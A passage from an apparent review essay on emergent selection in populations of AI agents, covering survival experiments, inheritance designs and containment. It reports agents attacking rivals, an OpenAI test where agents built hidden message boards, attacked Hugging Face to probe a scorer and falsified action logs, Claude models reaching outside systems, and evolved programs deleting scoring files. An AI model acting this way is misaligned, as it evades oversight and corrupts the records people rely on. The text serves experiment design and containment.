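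Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations on each of three models. Over the generations, resources rose markedly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly in every GPT-4o run. In the best run for each model, the share that agents donated rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. But cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation donations in those runs averaged 44% and 47%, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. The researchers suspect that cooperation can't develop if initial donations are below some threshold.

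In another version, agents could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a partner's. Claude populations did somewhat better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14.29% and ended up with far fewer resources.

The rise in cooperation among Claude agents looks like selection for generosity, but mutation bias could also have produced it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to revise any strategy towards giving more, donations would rise whichever agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes say that ruling this out would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, which they left for future work.

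The researchers found little evidence of selection. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six of ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Six is close to what chance would produce, and the researchers describe the effect as apparently quite weak. The results show that populations built on different models change in different ways, but not that the survival of the richest agents caused the change.

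The form of inheritance would also have weakened selection. Each new agent read the advice of all six survivors, so in effect it had six parents. If all the new agents averaged that advice, they would start with nearly the same strategy, and most of the differences among them would come from rewriting. An experimenter could keep lines of descent clear by letting each new agent inherit from one parent.

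### Agents that learn from one another

A single parent per copy doesn't account for everything an agent inherits if living agents can exchange messages or files. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), customer-service agents share a memory. They search it before starting a task, save lessons for future agents and correct entries they find incomplete. They also record which entries helped.

Suppose one of twenty booking agents writes in their shared memory that customers rarely change their dates. The other nineteen read the entry and stop asking for confirmation the same afternoon. The trait has spread to the whole population before the company has switched off or copied a single agent. In a family tree of the agents, it would appear in every lineage at once, as if the same mutation had arisen twenty times.

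Treating the notes as a population of their own makes more sense here. They vary, agents copy and revise them, and some last longer than others. A note that agents often look up can outlast its author even if it is wrong. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) points out that an overgeneralised note can persist and mislead later agents. Suzuki and Arita's experiment has this structure too, since no agent dies and only the words compete. To follow such a population, an experimenter needs to log which agent wrote each note, which agents read it and how it changed.

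Exchange can also use up the variation that selection needs. Stenzel and colleagues kept a "soup" of five texts and repeatedly had one of two small models rewrite one text with another as context. Eventually the new texts differed from their sources by only about two edits. Some of that convergence must come from the models themselves, because they also became repetitive when they worked alone. Comparing populations with and without exchange would separate the two effects.

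Some existing software would make this comparison easy. In *Prime Agent* (2026), saved entries normally belong to a single session, but an agent can request a global entry that later sessions can use. An experimenter could allow global entries in one set of runs and block them in another.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also change its own heritable material while it works. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a design with four editable parts: a system prompt, a memory, a set of skills, and subagents (helpers for particular jobs). A separate model call rereads the record of what the agent has done and updates all four parts without restarting the run. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills. Rana and Singh note that the design can also be combined with updates to the model itself, and cite it as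 a reason for their checklist.

A single agent that rewrites itself is not undergoing selection, because it leaves no copies. Once an operator copies such agents, the experimenter has to decide which version of the parent's files each copy receives. A copy can start with the parent's original files, without anything the parent has learned since, or with the files as they are when the copy is made, which include everything the parent has learned.

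The choice can change the result. Suppose all twenty booking agents delete the confirmation line from their own prompts during the week because it slows them down. If new copies receive their parents' original files, they will start by asking for confirmation again. If they receive the current files, the whole population will have stopped asking by Friday evening, but the company's rule for choosing survivors will not have caused the change. Running the experiment both ways would show how much self-rewriting contributes. Either way, the experimenter should save each agent's files when it starts and whenever it is copied, to distinguish changes within a lifetime from changes between generations.

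*Prime Agent* offers a partial solution by making the base prompt permanent and letting agents add notes, skills and memories around it. It also records the reason for each edit and can undo edits. An experimenter could put the trait under study in the base prompt, where only the mutation operator could change it, though an agent's later notes might still weaken the trait's effect.

Behaviour can change even when every inherited file stays the same. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* transfers an evolved harness and its edit history to a new model when developers replace the old one. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, which would change all the agents at once. An experimenter should therefore keep the model fixed throughout the experiment or repeat the pilot test after every replacement.

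## How agents survive, die and are replaced

After settling what copies inherit, an experimenter must decide what removes an agent and where its replacement comes from. The travel company makes both decisions by ranking its agents every Friday. Researchers who want to make fewer such decisions themselves usually give each agent a budget of money, energy or computing time, and remove any agent that uses it up.

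### Turning a budget into survival

A resource budget must set how agents gain resources, how much they use to keep running and, if they can reproduce, how much each copy requires. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a very simple budget. Its language-model agents live on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay where it is, gains 50 when it reaches a source, and dies when its energy runs out.

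Making a copy uses 150 units, as much as three sources supply. An agent that reproduces when it has 160 units is left with 10, enough for five moves, so it may starve if there is no food nearby. The amount a copy requires therefore affects which habits succeed. If it requires few units, agents that reproduce early can leave many descendants even if they die soon afterwards, but if it requires many more, only agents that survive long enough to save up will leave any.

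Running costs can also depend on how much an agent computes. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge agents for each call to their model according to the formula

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens the model generates and S is its size in billions of parameters, or weights. A response of 2,000 tokens costs 60 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 90 for one with 9 billion. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and the agent still pays for its tokens.

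The supply of resources determines how large the population can get. Food regenerates in Masumori and Ikegami's world, and when it was plentiful, the number of agents grew exponentially for 200 steps. In later runs, the researchers capped the population at 60 to prevent such growth and force the agents to interact. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the total amount of one resource, biomass, constant. Every agent needs a fixed amount of it to exist, and a dead agent's biomass returns to the ground where it died. The population reached a similar size within 50,000 steps whether it began with 128 agents or 8,192.

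### How much the researchers decide

Researchers have the most control when they score agents on a task and copy the winners, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had less control in the simulated market, where agents went bankrupt through their own spending, but the program still chose parents by ranking the survivors by profit.

Other experiments let agents spend energy to copy themselves, instead of ranking them. An agent reproduces when it has enough energy and chooses to, so the researchers set how much energy a copy requires but don't pick the parents. Masumori and Ikegami, and Bejjani and colleagues, use this method. So does *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a grid world where language-model agents also write texts that remain after they die.

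When agents must use resources to copy themselves, their fitness depends partly on their willingness to reproduce. In language-model agents, that willingness can depend on the prompt. In one version of *TerraLingua*, the prompt encouraged creativity and innovation. The agents wrote a lot but hardly foraged or reproduced, and their populations lasted 108 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard version. If only some agents in a population had carried that instruction, it would probably have disappeared quickly, even though the researchers had set no penalty for creativity.

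Researchers can also remove copying. An agent then contributes to the later population only by remaining in it, so its fitness depends entirely on whether it survives.

### When persistence is the only fitness

Suppose the travel company starts with a hundred agents and never replaces any. Half have a thrifty prompt and a 90% chance of surviving each week, and the other half have a wordy prompt and an 80% chance. After ten weeks, about 17 thrifty agents and 5 wordy ones remain. The thrifty share has risen from 50% to 76%, so selection has changed the population without any copying. But after a year, probably no agents would be left, and no new prompts would have appeared.

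The company could replace each lost agent with a new one, using the two original prompts equally often. Thrifty agents last ten weeks on average and wordy ones five, so the population would settle at two-thirds thrifty. If the company instead replaced lost agents with copies of randomly chosen survivors, the thrifty agents' survival advantage would compound from week to week, and their share would be 76% after ten weeks and over 99% after a year.

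Persistence-only designs can also reward agents for doing nothing. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, staying still uses half as much energy as moving, and an idle agent in *The Energy Society* loses only 10 units a round plus the tokens it uses to decide. If the starting budget is large enough, an agent that never works can outlast one that tries hard problems and fails. Before the main experiment, the experimenter should run an agent that always idles and check that it dies well before the run ends.

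### Programs that competed for memory

The best-known experiment without a task score is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992) and other papers. Processor time served as energy, and memory served as space. Ray wrote one ancestor, an 80-instruction program that measured its own length, requested a free block of memory, copied itself there and released the copy as a separate program.

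All the programs took turns on the processor. When memory filled up, a routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. Random changes to single bits created variation, in stored programs and during copying.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were quick to copy because they were short, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts and became rarer when hosts did. Some hosts evolved resistance to them. Others became parasites of the parasites, taking over the processor time of any program that tried to use their code. In some runs, self-sufficient programs also shrank, to as few as 22 instructions.

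Both persistence and copying mattered in Tierra, because a program that lasted without reproducing would eventually reach the front of the reaper's queue and be deleted. Ray wrote the rules for deletion, processor time and mutation, but he didn't choose which programs reproduced or score them for parasitism. People disagree about whether his rules make the selection designed.

### Can a written rule produce emergent selection?

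One objection is that the experimenter determines the outcome by setting the prices. In the simulated market, charging for tokens instead of wrong answers reversed the direction in which the population changed. *TerraLingua* raises this objection about its own agents, which inherit personality traits with small mutations. It calls the evolution of these traits "extrinsic" because the simulator fixes how traits vary and how agents are selected. It uses "intrinsic" only for the evolution of the texts, which agents invent, revise and reuse among themselves.

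Researchers can also try many survival rules and publish the one that produces a striking trait. Each run may then look undirected, even though the researchers in effect selected the trait by choosing the rule. Fixing the rule before the main runs would remove this problem.

The counterargument is that every environment has rules, and a rule can remove agents without specifying which traits should spread. People write bankruptcy law, but it doesn't specify how firms should treat their customers. If some ways of treating customers become more common because firms that treat customers differently fail, nobody has scored those practices. Emergent selection, as defined at the start, requires only that people set no score for the trait that changes, so it can occur in an environment that people built.

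The second argument is more convincing if we apply the label to individual traits rather than whole experiments. Ray's reaper in Tierra counted errors, so selection against errors was designed, while parasitism was emergent. Some traits still follow more directly from the rules than others. Anyone could have predicted short answers from the token market's prices, and a prompt's profit there did not depend on what other agents did. A parasite's success in Tierra depended on how many hosts surrounded it, which none of Ray's rules determined.

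An experimenter can test this by placing a successful variant among different agents. A terse arithmetic agent would earn the same whichever agents surrounded it, while a Tierra parasite would die out without hosts. If a variant succeeds only among certain agents, the written prices can't fully explain its spread.

### Selection without reproduction

The travel company's fixed stock of prompts shows that persistence can achieve little when replacements inherit nothing from survivors. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that selection can achieve more if agents change their surroundings. They require "memory" instead of heredity, meaning that the mix of variants in a population stays fairly stable over time. Memory can come from reproduction or from niche construction, in which organisms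 alter their environment in a way that helps later ones, as beavers do when they build dams.

The simulation contains two types of unit, A and B, neither of which can reproduce. The environment produces both at random, as a chemical process might produce two kinds of molecule. Each type has a production rate, a lifespan and a strength of niche construction, which is the ability to change its surroundings lastingly so that they produce more units of the same type. At regular intervals, an extinction removes every A and B, so only the altered environment can influence what appears next.

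In the first simulations, B started with twice A's production rate. When only A changed the environment and resources were unlimited, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B could also change the environment, but half as effectively as A, B was more common at first, but A later overtook it. With limited resources, A needed more than a dozen extinctions to become similarly dominant.

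Papale and colleagues then gave the two types equal production rates but let B last 20 steps and A only 10. Without niche construction, B dominated after every extinction, for the same reason that thrifty agents did in the replenished travel company. When only A could change the environment, it dominated despite its shorter life. When both could change the environment and A was twice as effective at it, the two types ended up about equally common. Doubling A's effectiveness again put A ahead even before the first extinction.

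The last simulation used a 10-by-10 grid of separate environments, only one of which produced A at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions and had almost entirely replaced B after 35, even though B still lasted twice as long.

These results show that the idea is consistent, but they depend on strong assumptions. The researchers built the model so that each unit's effect on the environment favours its own type, and they leave for future work what happens when such effects fade. The model also has no mutation, so the proportions of A and B can change but a third type can't appear.

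Papale and colleagues use descent to distinguish reproducing from causing more units like oneself. The effects of many units combine into a property of the place, so no later A has a particular earlier A as its parent. A sceptic could reply that the later units are still effectively offspring, because earlier units like them caused them. An experimenter doesn't need to settle this, because on either description the population changes without anyone copying its members.

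### Files and tools that agents leave behind

Papale and colleagues apply their theory to the origin of life and do not discuss AI agents, but a similar process could occur wherever agents leave files for their successors. Suppose the travel company deletes all twenty agents every Friday and starts twenty new ones from the same prompt, but keeps a shared folder of booking scripts. Agents that skip confirmation finish more bookings and save more scripts, and those scripts also skip confirmation. New agents reuse the scripts they find. Skipping confirmation could then become more common every week, even though the prompt never changes and no agent is a copy of another.

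For this to happen, a file must make later agents behave like the agent that wrote it. A script that converts currencies would help careful and careless agents equally, so it would favour neither. The file must also outlast the agents, so restarting them doesn't reset the experiment. The experimenter should clear the folder after each round in some runs and keep it in others, to measure how much of the change the files carry.

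*TerraLingua* includes a similar comparison. In its standard version, agents could read the texts they came across, and some used path markers left by another agent to find food. In a second version, agents could write texts but not perceive them. Altruistic acts were rarer in this version and aggression was the highest of the eight versions, so the texts probably affected how agents treated one another. But populations survived longer without readable texts, for an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 with them.

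This comparison can't show whether texts favour agents that resemble their writers. One agent put up a sign falsely warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others away and clear its own path. The sign could help its author for a while, but it would mislead any later agent that read and believed it, including one with the same personality. Persistent files are therefore not enough for the kind of selection that Papale and colleagues describe.

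### Evolving networks in a large world

Selection requires heritable differences, and Bejjani and colleagues' experiment clearly has them. Each agent runs on its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The first agents have random weights. When an agent has collected enough resources to reproduce, its offspring receives a copy of its weights with a little random noise added. The agents have no memory and do not learn, so their policies can change only between generations. The experiment also has no reward or task score.

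In one set of runs, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents needed water to live and biomass to reproduce. Some wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on dry land. In one typical run without a compass, these deaths gradually drained the ocean of the biomass that later agents needed to reproduce, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

In a comparable run where agents had a built-in compass, some began travelling inland around step 150,000 to collect the biomass and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted for all two million steps. This pattern of travelling inland and returning evolved in every run with a compass on grids of 256 by 256 cells or larger. Across 192 further runs on two grid sizes, the compass raised the rate at which the behaviour appeared about 35-fold, with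 a wide plausible range of 14 to 89.

Populations also grew much larger when agents could see. On the biggest ocean maps, populations with vision averaged about 63,000 agents, and those without it averaged about 23,000. Sighted agents attacked in 1.5% of their actions, compared with 6.5% for blind ones, but killed about three times as many agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues warn that the cause of the difference in attacks is hard to establish, partly because blind agents sometimes crowd together.

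The researchers list many variations of the experiment, but none makes survival or copying random. Even so, their evidence for selection is strong. Random noise does not tend to produce agents that walk inland, eat and return to the sea, and drift is unlikely to produce the same useful behaviour in run after run. This reasoning is much weaker for language-model agents, because the model that rewrites a prompt may already be biased towards some behaviours.

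### Attack and reproduction without inheritance

Masumori and Ikegami's agents also reproduce and die, but the researchers describe no inherited differences among them. Every agent in a condition has the same system prompt, which includes no instruction to survive but does include the rules that agents die without energy and can kill others to take theirs. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Most did so soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while some saved up much more first.

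Variation in when agents reproduce is not enough for selection. Agents that reproduce early may leave more descendants, but those descendants start with the same prompt as every other agent, so they are no more likely to reproduce early.

The most widely quoted result comes from trials with two agents, each with 20 units of energy and no food available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of its trials. When the prompt also described the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

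All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the agent attacked less when told it was playing a game. The drop could equally mean that the behaviour depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

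In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% on a safe route to 33.3%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami attribute survival-oriented behaviour to the models' training text. This is plausible, and it would mean the behaviour was present before the first agent died.

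If so, Boudry's estimate that self-preservation would take thousands of generations to evolve may be far too high, because selection would only have to make existing behaviour more common. An experimenter could test whether selection does this by giving agents different inherited instructions about attacking and seeing which ones spread.

### Survival pressure and mating pressure

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied how hard it was for agents to stay alive. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is often best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a 9-by-9 grid, where they could also trade and fight. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn, called upkeep, and died when it ran out.

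| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure. The total number of trades was highest there, but the harshest game lasted only 20 turns. Agents in that game traded about twice as often per turn as those under the lowest upkeep, even though many soon died. The peak also comes from a single run at upkeep 5, and Pasichnyk acknowledges that single runs don't allow tests of statistical significance.

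The agents in these runs did not reproduce, but they differed in strength, speed, endurance and three other attributes, so selection by persistence was possible. Strong agents, for example, might have survived more often. Pasichnyk's results focus on trades, attacks and the number of survivors. A test for selection would compare the attributes of the agents that survived and those that died across many runs, because one to four survivors per game are too few to separate selection from luck.

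Another run added inheritance. Eight agents could propose reproduction, and eight others could accept or refuse. Offspring inherited the average of their parents' attributes, with mutations. Seventeen attempts produced three offspring, and no agent attacked another during the 40 turns. Pasichnyk attributes the absence of attacks to competition for mates, but the run also had a smaller grid and new actions. Selection had almost no opportunity to change behaviour with only three offspring, so if the mating rules stopped the attacks, it was probably by changing how the founding agents behaved.

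### Five models on an energy budget

The agents in *The Energy Society* cannot reproduce. Three run on small models and two on larger ones, and each keeps its model for all 30 rounds. Hansen and colleagues tell them to stay active and to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. An agent with no energy shuts down, but a donation from another agent can restart it.

When agents pursued their own energy, all three small models stayed active to the end of all five runs. The two larger models lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average, and no agent donated energy to restart them. The share of small models among the active agents rose from 60% to 100%. This could count as selection by Papale and colleagues' broad definition, since a lasting difference between agents affected which ones remained.

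It is a poor test of emergent selection, though, because the researchers penalized size directly by making each token use more energy for larger models. Output length mattered even more. The largest model used about 3.6 times as much energy per round as one of the small ones, but only 1.5 times as much per token, so it must have generated about 2.4 times as many tokens. Each model had only one agent, so no one can tell whether the largest model generated more tokens because of its size or because of some other feature.

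Hansen and colleagues also ran a version without the size penalty, and no agent shut down. But they removed the penalty by lowering the energy deducted per token to the same amount for every model. This cut the deduction to half its old level for the small models and to a third for the largest. The larger agents may have survived because energy became plentiful rather than because the deductions became equal. Deducting the old average amount per token from every model would distinguish between the two explanations.

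The cooperative version shows how reversible death can weaken selection. Agents told to maximise the group's total energy donated to restart the two larger models, which then stayed active for 19.2 and 10.4 rounds on average. Donations made up 29% of one small model's actions, and it shut down in two of the five runs. The donations were a response to the stated goal, because the same models made none when told to maximise their own energy. Sabotage was rare in both versions. Agents could make a job worthless to others, but only one did so, four times in total.

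### The combination that is still missing

*TerraLingua* comes closer to an experiment on emergent selection with language-model agents. Its worlds start with 20 agents, which live for at most 100 steps and can use energy to reproduce. In most versions, each agent has a set of personality scores between −1 and 1. Offspring inherit these scores, each with a 50% chance of changing by a small random amount. Populations in the standard version lasted 1,671 steps on average, long enough for at least 16 successive generations.

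Two other causes could still produce results that look like selection. The program replaces any score beyond −1 or 1 with the limit, so scores would collect at the extremes with repeated copying even if personality had no effect on survival. The scores may also barely affect behaviour, as Moroni and colleagues found with their inherited number. A version without personality scores shows whether personality matters to the society as a whole, but not which scores selection favours. Showing that would require a neutral run with the same mutations and the same number of deaths and births.

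| Study | Language-model agents? | Source of new agents | Heritable differences | Neutral run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Yes | Copies of the most profitable agents | System prompts | Yes |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Yes | Agents pay to reproduce | None described | No |
| Pasichnyk, survival runs | Yes | None | Attributes, but nothing inherits them | No |
| Pasichnyk, mating run | Yes | Pairs of agents pay to reproduce | Attributes | No |
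| *The Energy Society* | Yes | None, but donations restart agents | Models, but nothing inherits them | No |
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Agents pay to reproduce | Personality scores | No |
| Bejjani and colleagues | No | Agents pay to reproduce | Network weights | No |

As of October 2026, no published study appears to combine language-model agents, persistence as the only source of fitness and a neutral run. The simulated market has language-model agents and a neutral run, but its ranking of parents adds a second source of fitness. *The Energy Society* could make persistence the only source of fitness with fairly small changes. The experimenter would start many agents on one model with several different prompts, rule out donations, and replace each dead agent from a fixed stock of those prompts. In some runs, the experimenter would also need to clear the shared files at each replacement, since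 agents could otherwise use them to influence their successors without being copied.

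## Containment and limits on copying

Clearing shared files between agents works only if the experimenter knows where all the files are. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack was to find out how an automated scorer worked.

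The message board let agents that started later use what earlier ones had learned. This made it an unplanned channel of inheritance, although no one was studying selection and the agents were not a breeding population. A selection experiment would be more vulnerable to such a channel, because it runs for many generations and keeps whatever succeeds.

### What has to stay inside

Containment has to cover the running agents, their heritable material, and any channel through which either could leave or mix. Heritable material can escape even while every experimental agent stays in its enclosure, for example if someone at the travel company pastes an evolved prompt into the live booking system. A channel is anything that one agent can write and another can read, including file names, logs and temporary storage.

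The OpenAI case shows how much agents can pass through such a channel. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board. The older agent gave it a dossier of unfinished work, and the new agent went on to assign jobs to hundreds of others. When a fault reset an agent's memory to an earlier state, its messages stayed on the board. Agents also used the board to share a technique for falsifying records of an agent's actions, which METR found in about 7% of the transcripts. These figures are approximate because METR used AI agents to read most of the material and found that they made mistakes.

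The technical report from OpenAI describes another route, through the model's weights. Starting in May, agents left notes for one another during training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later, agents whose model had been trained while the earlier notes existed found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI thinks the training probably made the idea more obvious to them. An experimenter who resets a population therefore has to reset everything the agents could change, including any weights.

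Neither report shows that selection shaped the messages. Some techniques spread further than others, but no one compared their spread with what chance or the model's own tendencies would have produced.

Mixing between runs also ruins an experiment, even if nothing escapes. Pilgrim and colleagues could treat their ten runs of each market as ten independent results because a prompt in one run could not influence another. If the runs had shared a folder, a terse prompt that arose once could have spread to all ten, which would have made the p-values meaningless.

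### Layers of containment

The experimenter should simulate money, customers and computing power wherever the research question can be answered without real ones. In the simulated market, an agent's balance was a number in a program, so there was no real account to steal from. Agents with access to real services may look for real resources. In one incident from Anthropic's assessment of its own failed containment, a Claude model that needed a paid service searched online for a way to pay for it.

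That incident was one of four in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment, without other layers of protection. It now asks its partners to block all outside connections except the one to the model, and to verify the settings before every test.

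A small model can run on a computer with no network, but its weights are then inside the enclosure, where agents might reach them. If the model runs on its developer's computers instead, the weights stay outside, but the agents need one network connection to use it. Experiments in which agents inherit prompts can use either arrangement. If agents inherit adapters or weights, the experimenter usually needs to run the model locally, and the case for a computer without a network is much stronger.

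Agents should also have no passwords or access keys that work outside the experiment. In May, OpenAI's agents built their first message board without exploiting any security flaw, using a credential the company had given to many of them. Giving each agent a separate identity, valid only within its own run, would make sharing between agents harder and show which agent wrote each file.

Each run needs its own storage, and the agents must not be able to change the scoring files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes an example from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. The scoring routine compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One program deleted those files, and a flaw in the routine then gave every program a perfect score. Separate storage would have limited the damage to one program, and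 read-only files would have prevented it.

The experimenter must also keep the records where agents can't alter them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record show one action while they carried out another, mostly as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Even small alterations matter in a selection experiment, because a false family tree could make a trait that spread through messages appear to have spread by copying.

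Instructions are another layer of containment, though a weak one. Anthropic recommends telling agents what they must not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that they have no internet access. In an evolving population, this instruction has to stay outside the heritable text. Otherwise the rewriting model may delete it, and selection may favour agents that lack it.

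Adding layers of containment helps only if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each fail in one run out of a hundred, all three will fail together in about one run in a million. If they all depend on the same settings file, one mistake can disable them all, and the risk of all three failing together is still about one in a hundred.

When the experiment ends, someone has to destroy the evolved material or put it in sealed storage. Destruction is safer, but it prevents other researchers from checking the result. Prompts that make an arithmetic agent terse are harmless enough to publish, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, but weights that evolved under pressure to avoid shutdown would not be. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage and removed other copies, but six days after reporting that it had shut down every version, it found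 one more still running. Keeping a register of every copy from the start would make stray copies easier to find.

### A separate program makes the copies

Agents in a contained experiment should be able to request a copy but not make one. The request can be a fixed signal with no text, so it can't carry a message. A separate program, which the agents cannot reach, checks whether the rules allow another agent. If so, it takes the parent's saved files, applies the mutation operator and starts the new agent in its own storage. It also records the parent, the time and every change to the text.

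The program should also record refused copying requests. If the rules block most requests, the family tree shows little about which agents would have multiplied without those rules, and the list of requests can supply that information.

A language model used as the mutation operator has to read the parent's prompt and can be influenced by it. A line such as "keep these instructions exactly as they are" might survive rewriting more often than other lines and become common for that reason alone. The rewriting model should therefore have no tools, and the copying program should accept only text from it, up to a fixed length.

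Rana and Singh propose similar limits for commercial systems. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to sign each variant and be able to revoke it. A digital signature is a code that shows who approved a file. In an experiment, the copying program could sign each new agent, and the computers could be set to run only agents with valid signatures. Revoking a lineage's signatures would then stop all its members from running.

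Without a limit on the number of agents, even slow copying soon produces a very large population. Suppose 20 agents double every 10 steps. After 100 steps, there are 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 of them. If each agent costs one cent per step, the first 100 steps cost $2,046 and the next ten cost $2,048, so an experimenter who checks the bill every ten steps could find that it has doubled since the last check.

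### How each limit changes what succeeds

The simplest limit is a fixed number of places. Once they are full, an agent can be copied only when another dies, and this can reverse which agents do best. Suppose a population contains 50 hasty agents and 50 durable ones. In each step, a hasty agent has a 30% chance of requesting a copy and a 20% chance of dying, while a durable agent has a 10% chance of requesting a copy and a 2% chance of dying. The table shows the average result of one step if the copying program fills free places by choosing among the requests at random.

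| | Hasty agents | Durable agents |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths | 10 | 1 |
| Requests for a copy | 15 | 5 |
| After one step, no limit | 55 | 54 |
| After one step, 100 places | 48.25 | 51.75 |

Without a limit, hasty agents grow by 10% per step and durable ones by 8%, so hasty agents gradually take over. With a limit of 100 agents, the 11 deaths leave room for only 11 of the 20 requested copies, and the hasty agents no longer replace their own dead. Success in a full population depends on how many requests an agent makes in its lifetime, which averages 1.5 for a hasty agent and 5 for a durable one.

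The rule for filling free places also affects selection. Filling places on a first-come, first-served basis favours agents that ask quickly, while a lottery that counts every request as an entry favours agents that ask often. Limiting each agent to one entry per place removes the advantage of repeated requests, though agents that never ask will still leave no copies.

In worlds where agents can attack one another, as in Masumori and Ikegami's, a full population may also favour aggression, because each killing frees a place. If that place is filled by a lottery among twenty agents, the attacker would gain little more than any other survivor, but selection would strongly favour killing if the program gave the place to the killer.

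A cap on generations limits how far a lineage can change, since each copy is one more chance for mutation. It limits population size much less, because an agent can have many direct copies. In the example of the 20 agents that double every 10 steps, if none dies, a cap at the third generation after the founders still allows 3,520 agents after 100 steps, compared with 20,480 without the cap.

This cap favours agents that survive over agents that replace themselves. Suppose one type of agent lives for a single round and leaves two copies, while another type survives and makes one copy per round. Both types double every round, so one agent of each type becomes eight after three rounds. In the fourth round, all eight short-lived agents are in the last permitted generation, so they die without leaving copies. The long-lived type grows to 15, because seven of its eight agents are from earlier generations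 and can still reproduce. An experimenter who didn't know about this effect might conclude that the environment had selected for long life.

A spending ceiling for the whole run is mainly an emergency stop, but it can distort comparisons between runs. If a population of terse agents costs $2 per round and a wordy one costs $5, a $100 ceiling ends the first after 50 rounds and the second after 20. The terse population will have had more rounds in which to change, so the experimenter should compare the two at round 20. If the agents within a run share one budget, the ceiling also favours those that spend early, because the others can spend whatever an agent saves.

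An agent close to its spending limit may also behave differently because it has little left to lose. On OpenAI's message board, some agents looked for others that had almost used up their budgets and persuaded them to try risky experiments for the benefit of the group. An experimenter who measured cooperation only in an agent's last few steps could mistake this effect for an inherited willingness to help.

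Limits can also fail because they measure the wrong thing. In another GenProg project that Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, using no processor time, so they never reached the limit. In a population of language-model agents, a limit on tokens alone could favour agents that occupy places in the population while waiting indefinitely. A limit on elapsed time would prevent this.

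### When screening becomes selection

Testing each new agent and removing any that behave dangerously is an obvious precaution, but it also selects for agents that pass the test, including any whose dangerous behaviour the test misses.

The best-known example comes from Avida, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete, as in Tierra. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Avida's co-creator Charles Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to separate resistance to harmful mutations from these gains in speed. He had the system pause at each mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

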